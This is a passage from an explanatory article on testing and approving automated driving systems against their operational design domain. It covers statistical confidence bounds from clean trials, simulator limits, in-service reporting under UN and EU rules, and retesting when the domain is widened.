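The test at 10 m per second goes beyond what the maker claimed. The car may fail to report the exit by 200 m, but the test shows whether the delay grows as calculated. A report at 190 m would confirm the calculation, but one at 120 m would mean something else is wrong.

Combined limits need separate tests. For the rain rule, the tester would try rainfall above and below 4 mm/h at speeds above and below 80 km/h. The tester should also try fog and rain together, because spray may disturb the visibility sensor.

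Testers should repeat the crossings with neither the driver nor a remote operator responding. The San Francisco power cut showed the need for this test. In October 2026, the United Kingdom suggested that the UN group consider requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive (GlobalAutoRegs).

One of the EU's valet-parking tests checks whether the car can detect the smallest vulnerable road user that its maker says it can. The tester places an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve and at the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. A pass shows only that the car meets its declared limit. If the maker declares a standing adult, the test doesn't cover a crawling child, so the assessor also has to judge whether the declared size is acceptable. The rules give the authority some basis for this judgement, because they separately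 require the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the motorway car goes through 3,000 exits in tests and its monitor misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the car misses each exit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

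(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

| Trials | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 in 11 |
| 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 in 630 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 1 in 390 |

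Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the car leaves its ODD. If 10,000 cars each drive themselves for 300 hours a year and leave their ODD once every ten hours, the fleet has 300,000 exits a year. The tests would be consistent with up to 300 missed exits a year, most of which would probably end without a crash. To show that the fleet misses fewer than one a year, the maker would need about 900,000 trials without a miss.

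The bound also applies only to the mix of exits in the tests. If 2,970 of the 3,000 trials were at the end of the mapped motorway and 30 were in fog, the tests would provide very little evidence about fog. Based on those 30 trials alone, the miss rate in fog could be as high as 1 in 11.

Similar trials count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 3,000 trials come from 60 fog banks, each crossed 50 times. If the result depended entirely on the fog bank, there would really be only 60 trials, and the bound would be about 1 in 21. With a weaker link between crossings of the same fog bank, statisticians divide the number of trials by

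1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. For m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, this is 10.8. The 3,000 trials are then worth about 278 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 93.

Simulated trials share something else: the simulator. If its model of fog is wrong, every run contains the same mistake, and artificial fog has already proved a poor guide to how image models perform in real fog. Say there is a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that hides a real miss rate of 1 in 50. The overall chance of missing a real exit is then at least

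0.05 × 1/50 = 1 in 1,000

even after a million clean simulated trials. A few real trials help much more. If the real miss rate were 1 in 50, the car would get through 100 real exits without a miss only 13% of the time. After 100 clean ones, the chance that the simulator is hiding this fault drops from 5% to about 0.7%, and the floor on the miss rate drops to about 1 in 7,000.

An amendment proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For the visibility boundary, useful documentation would state which kinds of simulated fog the manufacturer has compared with real measurements.

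A maker can also spoil the statistics by reusing trials. If the monitor misses two exits in 3,000 trials and the engineers fix it, a clean rerun of the same trials partly reflects a fix made for those two misses. The engineers need new trials to test the final version.

### Evidence from service

The maker has to keep collecting evidence after approval. Under the UN rules, it must report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The car also needs a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs summarises recommendations for the recorder, which include time-stamped records of ODD exits and fallback responses, with more detailed data around events such as collisions.

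EU rules require the automated driving system to record each minimal risk manoeuvre, each minimal risk condition reached and each request to a remote operator. Each record must include the position, the time to within a second, the software version and, as appropriate, the reason. The rules do not list exits from the operational design domain separately, so an assessor would have to find them through the recorded reasons.

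Neither kind of record will show the most important exits, which are the ones the car fails to detect. A car that doesn't recognise fog won't log an exit when it drives into it. If the three Waymo cars that drove into closed work zones near Burlingame never recognised the closures, a log of detected exits would have omitted all three. To find missed exits, the maker has to compare the cars' routes with independent data, such as readings from roadside visibility sensors and the operator's list of lane closures. For this, the maker needs each car's position throughout the trip as well as at recorded events.

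Assessors also want warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible indicators on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators concern traffic conflicts in general, and a more direct indicator for the visibility boundary would be how far the car could still see when it reported each exit. If that distance shrank from 215 to 203 m over a winter, the maker could clean or recalibrate the sensors before the car began to report exits too late.

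What makers have to report is still in dispute. As SAE pointed out, the UN rules don't require a report when a car reaches its MRC in an unsafe place. They also don't require one for conflicts with other traffic on the way there. SAE's April 2026 proposal would not have added these reporting requirements, because it concerned the guidance, which cannot create obligations. The reasoning suggests that SAE wanted the guidance to match the regulation's narrower wording (GlobalAutoRegs).

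There is no sign that the gap has been closed. A British paper for the October meeting still listed reporting and data recording after an MRC among the issues to examine (GlobalAutoRegs). In-service reporting is on the agenda again when the working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December (GlobalAutoRegs). The simplest fix would be for the maker to report the location and duration of every stop, without having to decide which places were unsafe.

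In a similar disagreement, one proposal would delete "collision" from the guidance's examples of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or someone else's fault (GlobalAutoRegs). That is true of some collisions, as the Cruise crash partly illustrates. But the maker should still report every collision to an assessor, under this heading or another, because it is not the best judge of whether its own car was at fault.

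### Can a maker narrow the domain to avoid hard requirements?

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries of the ODD. The car has to handle foreseeable critical situations only within that ODD, and unreasonable risk is also assessed within it. A manufacturer whose car drives badly in rain above 4 mm/h can therefore exclude such rain from the ODD and never has to show that the car can drive in it.

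But every exclusion creates other duties. If the maker excludes rain, the car no longer has to drive in it, but must detect it, anticipate it and stop safely when it comes. The duty to anticipate exits should also prevent the most abusive exclusions. A maker could write "no pedestrians on the carriageway" into the ODD, but the car can't anticipate a person who steps out from behind a parked lorry, so an authority would have good grounds to reject that condition.

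Narrowing the domain can also make the car less safe overall. Suppose the car meets rain above 10 mm/h once every 200 hours and rain above 4 mm/h once every 20 hours. If its monitor misses 1 exit in 1,000, lowering the limit from 10 to 4 mm/h raises the rate of missed exits from one every 200,000 hours to one every 20,000. The car also has to hand over or stop ten times as often.

The EU regulation sets no direct limit on how often this may happen. One provision compares the car's risk with that of similar transport "within the operational domain" rather than within the ODD. That wording might cover the stops that follow an exit, but the regulation doesn't define the term, and the difference may be accidental. The objection is therefore partly right. Narrowing the ODD is legitimate, and often sensible for a new system, but the assessor should ask for the expected number of exits on the roads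 where the car will operate, because a car that leaves its ODD every 20 minutes is unsuitable for its route even if it recognises every exit.

### Do written limits suit end-to-end systems?

In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does the whole driving task, from interpreting sensor data to deciding what to do. Japan wrote in an October 2026 paper for the UN working group that such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and can lower costs by depending less on detailed maps. It also listed concerns that outsiders can see little of the model's decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is hard to find (GlobalAutoRegs).

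Such systems weaken the case for some written limits. The motorway car is restricted to mapped roads because its software needs the map. A model that works without a map doesn't need that limit, but it may fail in unusual scenes that no list of attributes describes. The runway detector had the same problem, since it was wrong about as often inside its landing cone as outside.

A written limit can still restrict where people use the system, as it can for any learned component. A separate visibility sensor can stop an end-to-end car in fog, as it can any other car. Testers also use the limit to decide where to test. Without one, the maker would have to show that the car can drive everywhere.

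Written limits still suit a car driven by a single model, but the safety case has less support. In a car with separate parts, the assessor can check the sensor error, the threshold and the braking one at a time. If one model does everything, including recognising the boundary, most of the argument has to rest on trials, and it takes a great many to show that the model rarely misses the boundary. Retraining makes this worse because it may change the car's behaviour anywhere in the domain. Keeping the boundary monitor outside the model preserves much of the argument.

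Governments and industry seem to be moving in this direction. Japan later reported a common view that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be a special case. Japan now proposes to discuss whether the regulation or the guidance needs changes, with explainability as a basis for finding the causes of failures (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Widening the domain after deployment

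A maker may want to widen an ODD once the car has proved reliable. Suppose the maker of the motorway car wants it to drive in fog with visibility as low as 100 m. With a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car doing 80 km/h needs 84 m to stop, so the maker adds a rule limiting the car to 80 km/h when visibility is below 200 m.

The new part of the domain covers visibility from 100 to 200 m at up to 80 km/h, but the maker has to retest more than that:

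| What to retest | Reason |
|---|---|
| Driving with 100 to 200 m of visibility | Nobody designed or tested the car for this before |
| The new boundary at 100 m | The monitor needs a new threshold, and the trials at 200 m don't transfer |
| The old boundary at 200 m | The car must now slow down there instead of handing over |
| Fog combined with rain, darkness or spray | These combinations were outside the old ODD |
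| Handovers and safe stops in fog | Following drivers may see the stopped car too late |
| A sample of the old domain | The update may have changed how the car drives in clear weather |

The old boundary is easy to overlook. Slowing from 130 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 6.9 seconds. If visibility falls by 5 m per second, the car has to start slowing at a reading of

200 + 20 + 5 × (2 + 6.9) ≈ 265 m

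rather than 230. A maker who tested only the new boundary could miss this and let the car enter the fog too fast.

The maker then has to revise the safety case and the operating manual and take the change to the authority. Under the EU regulation, the maker must show that its process for software updates is sound. The record of each event must identify the software that was running, so an assessor can separate the evidence from before and after the change. Under the regulation, makers and authorities are also to avoid duplicating tests where possible. That is reasonable for unchanged parts, such as the parking brake, but a retrained detector needs new tests throughout the domain.

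When the ODD is extended to a new area, the old evidence may not apply. A draft of the UN guidance on safety cases used the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows", and the research group WMG proposed adding traffic density and types of dynamic element (GlobalAutoRegs). All four are worth checking for an extension. A second motorway with the same signs and rules may still have denser traffic, or farm vehicles that the car has never encountered.

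Before widening the ODD, makers can collect some evidence by letting the software calculate what it would do in fog while a human drives. This tests the monitor well, but not the driving, because other drivers respond to what the human does. A limited release comes next, but evidence accumulates slowly. If 100 cars each drive ten hours a day and meet fog with visibility below 100 m once every 100 hours, together they cross the new boundary ten times a day and need 300 days to reach 3,000 crossings. Many of those crossings will have been in the same fog.
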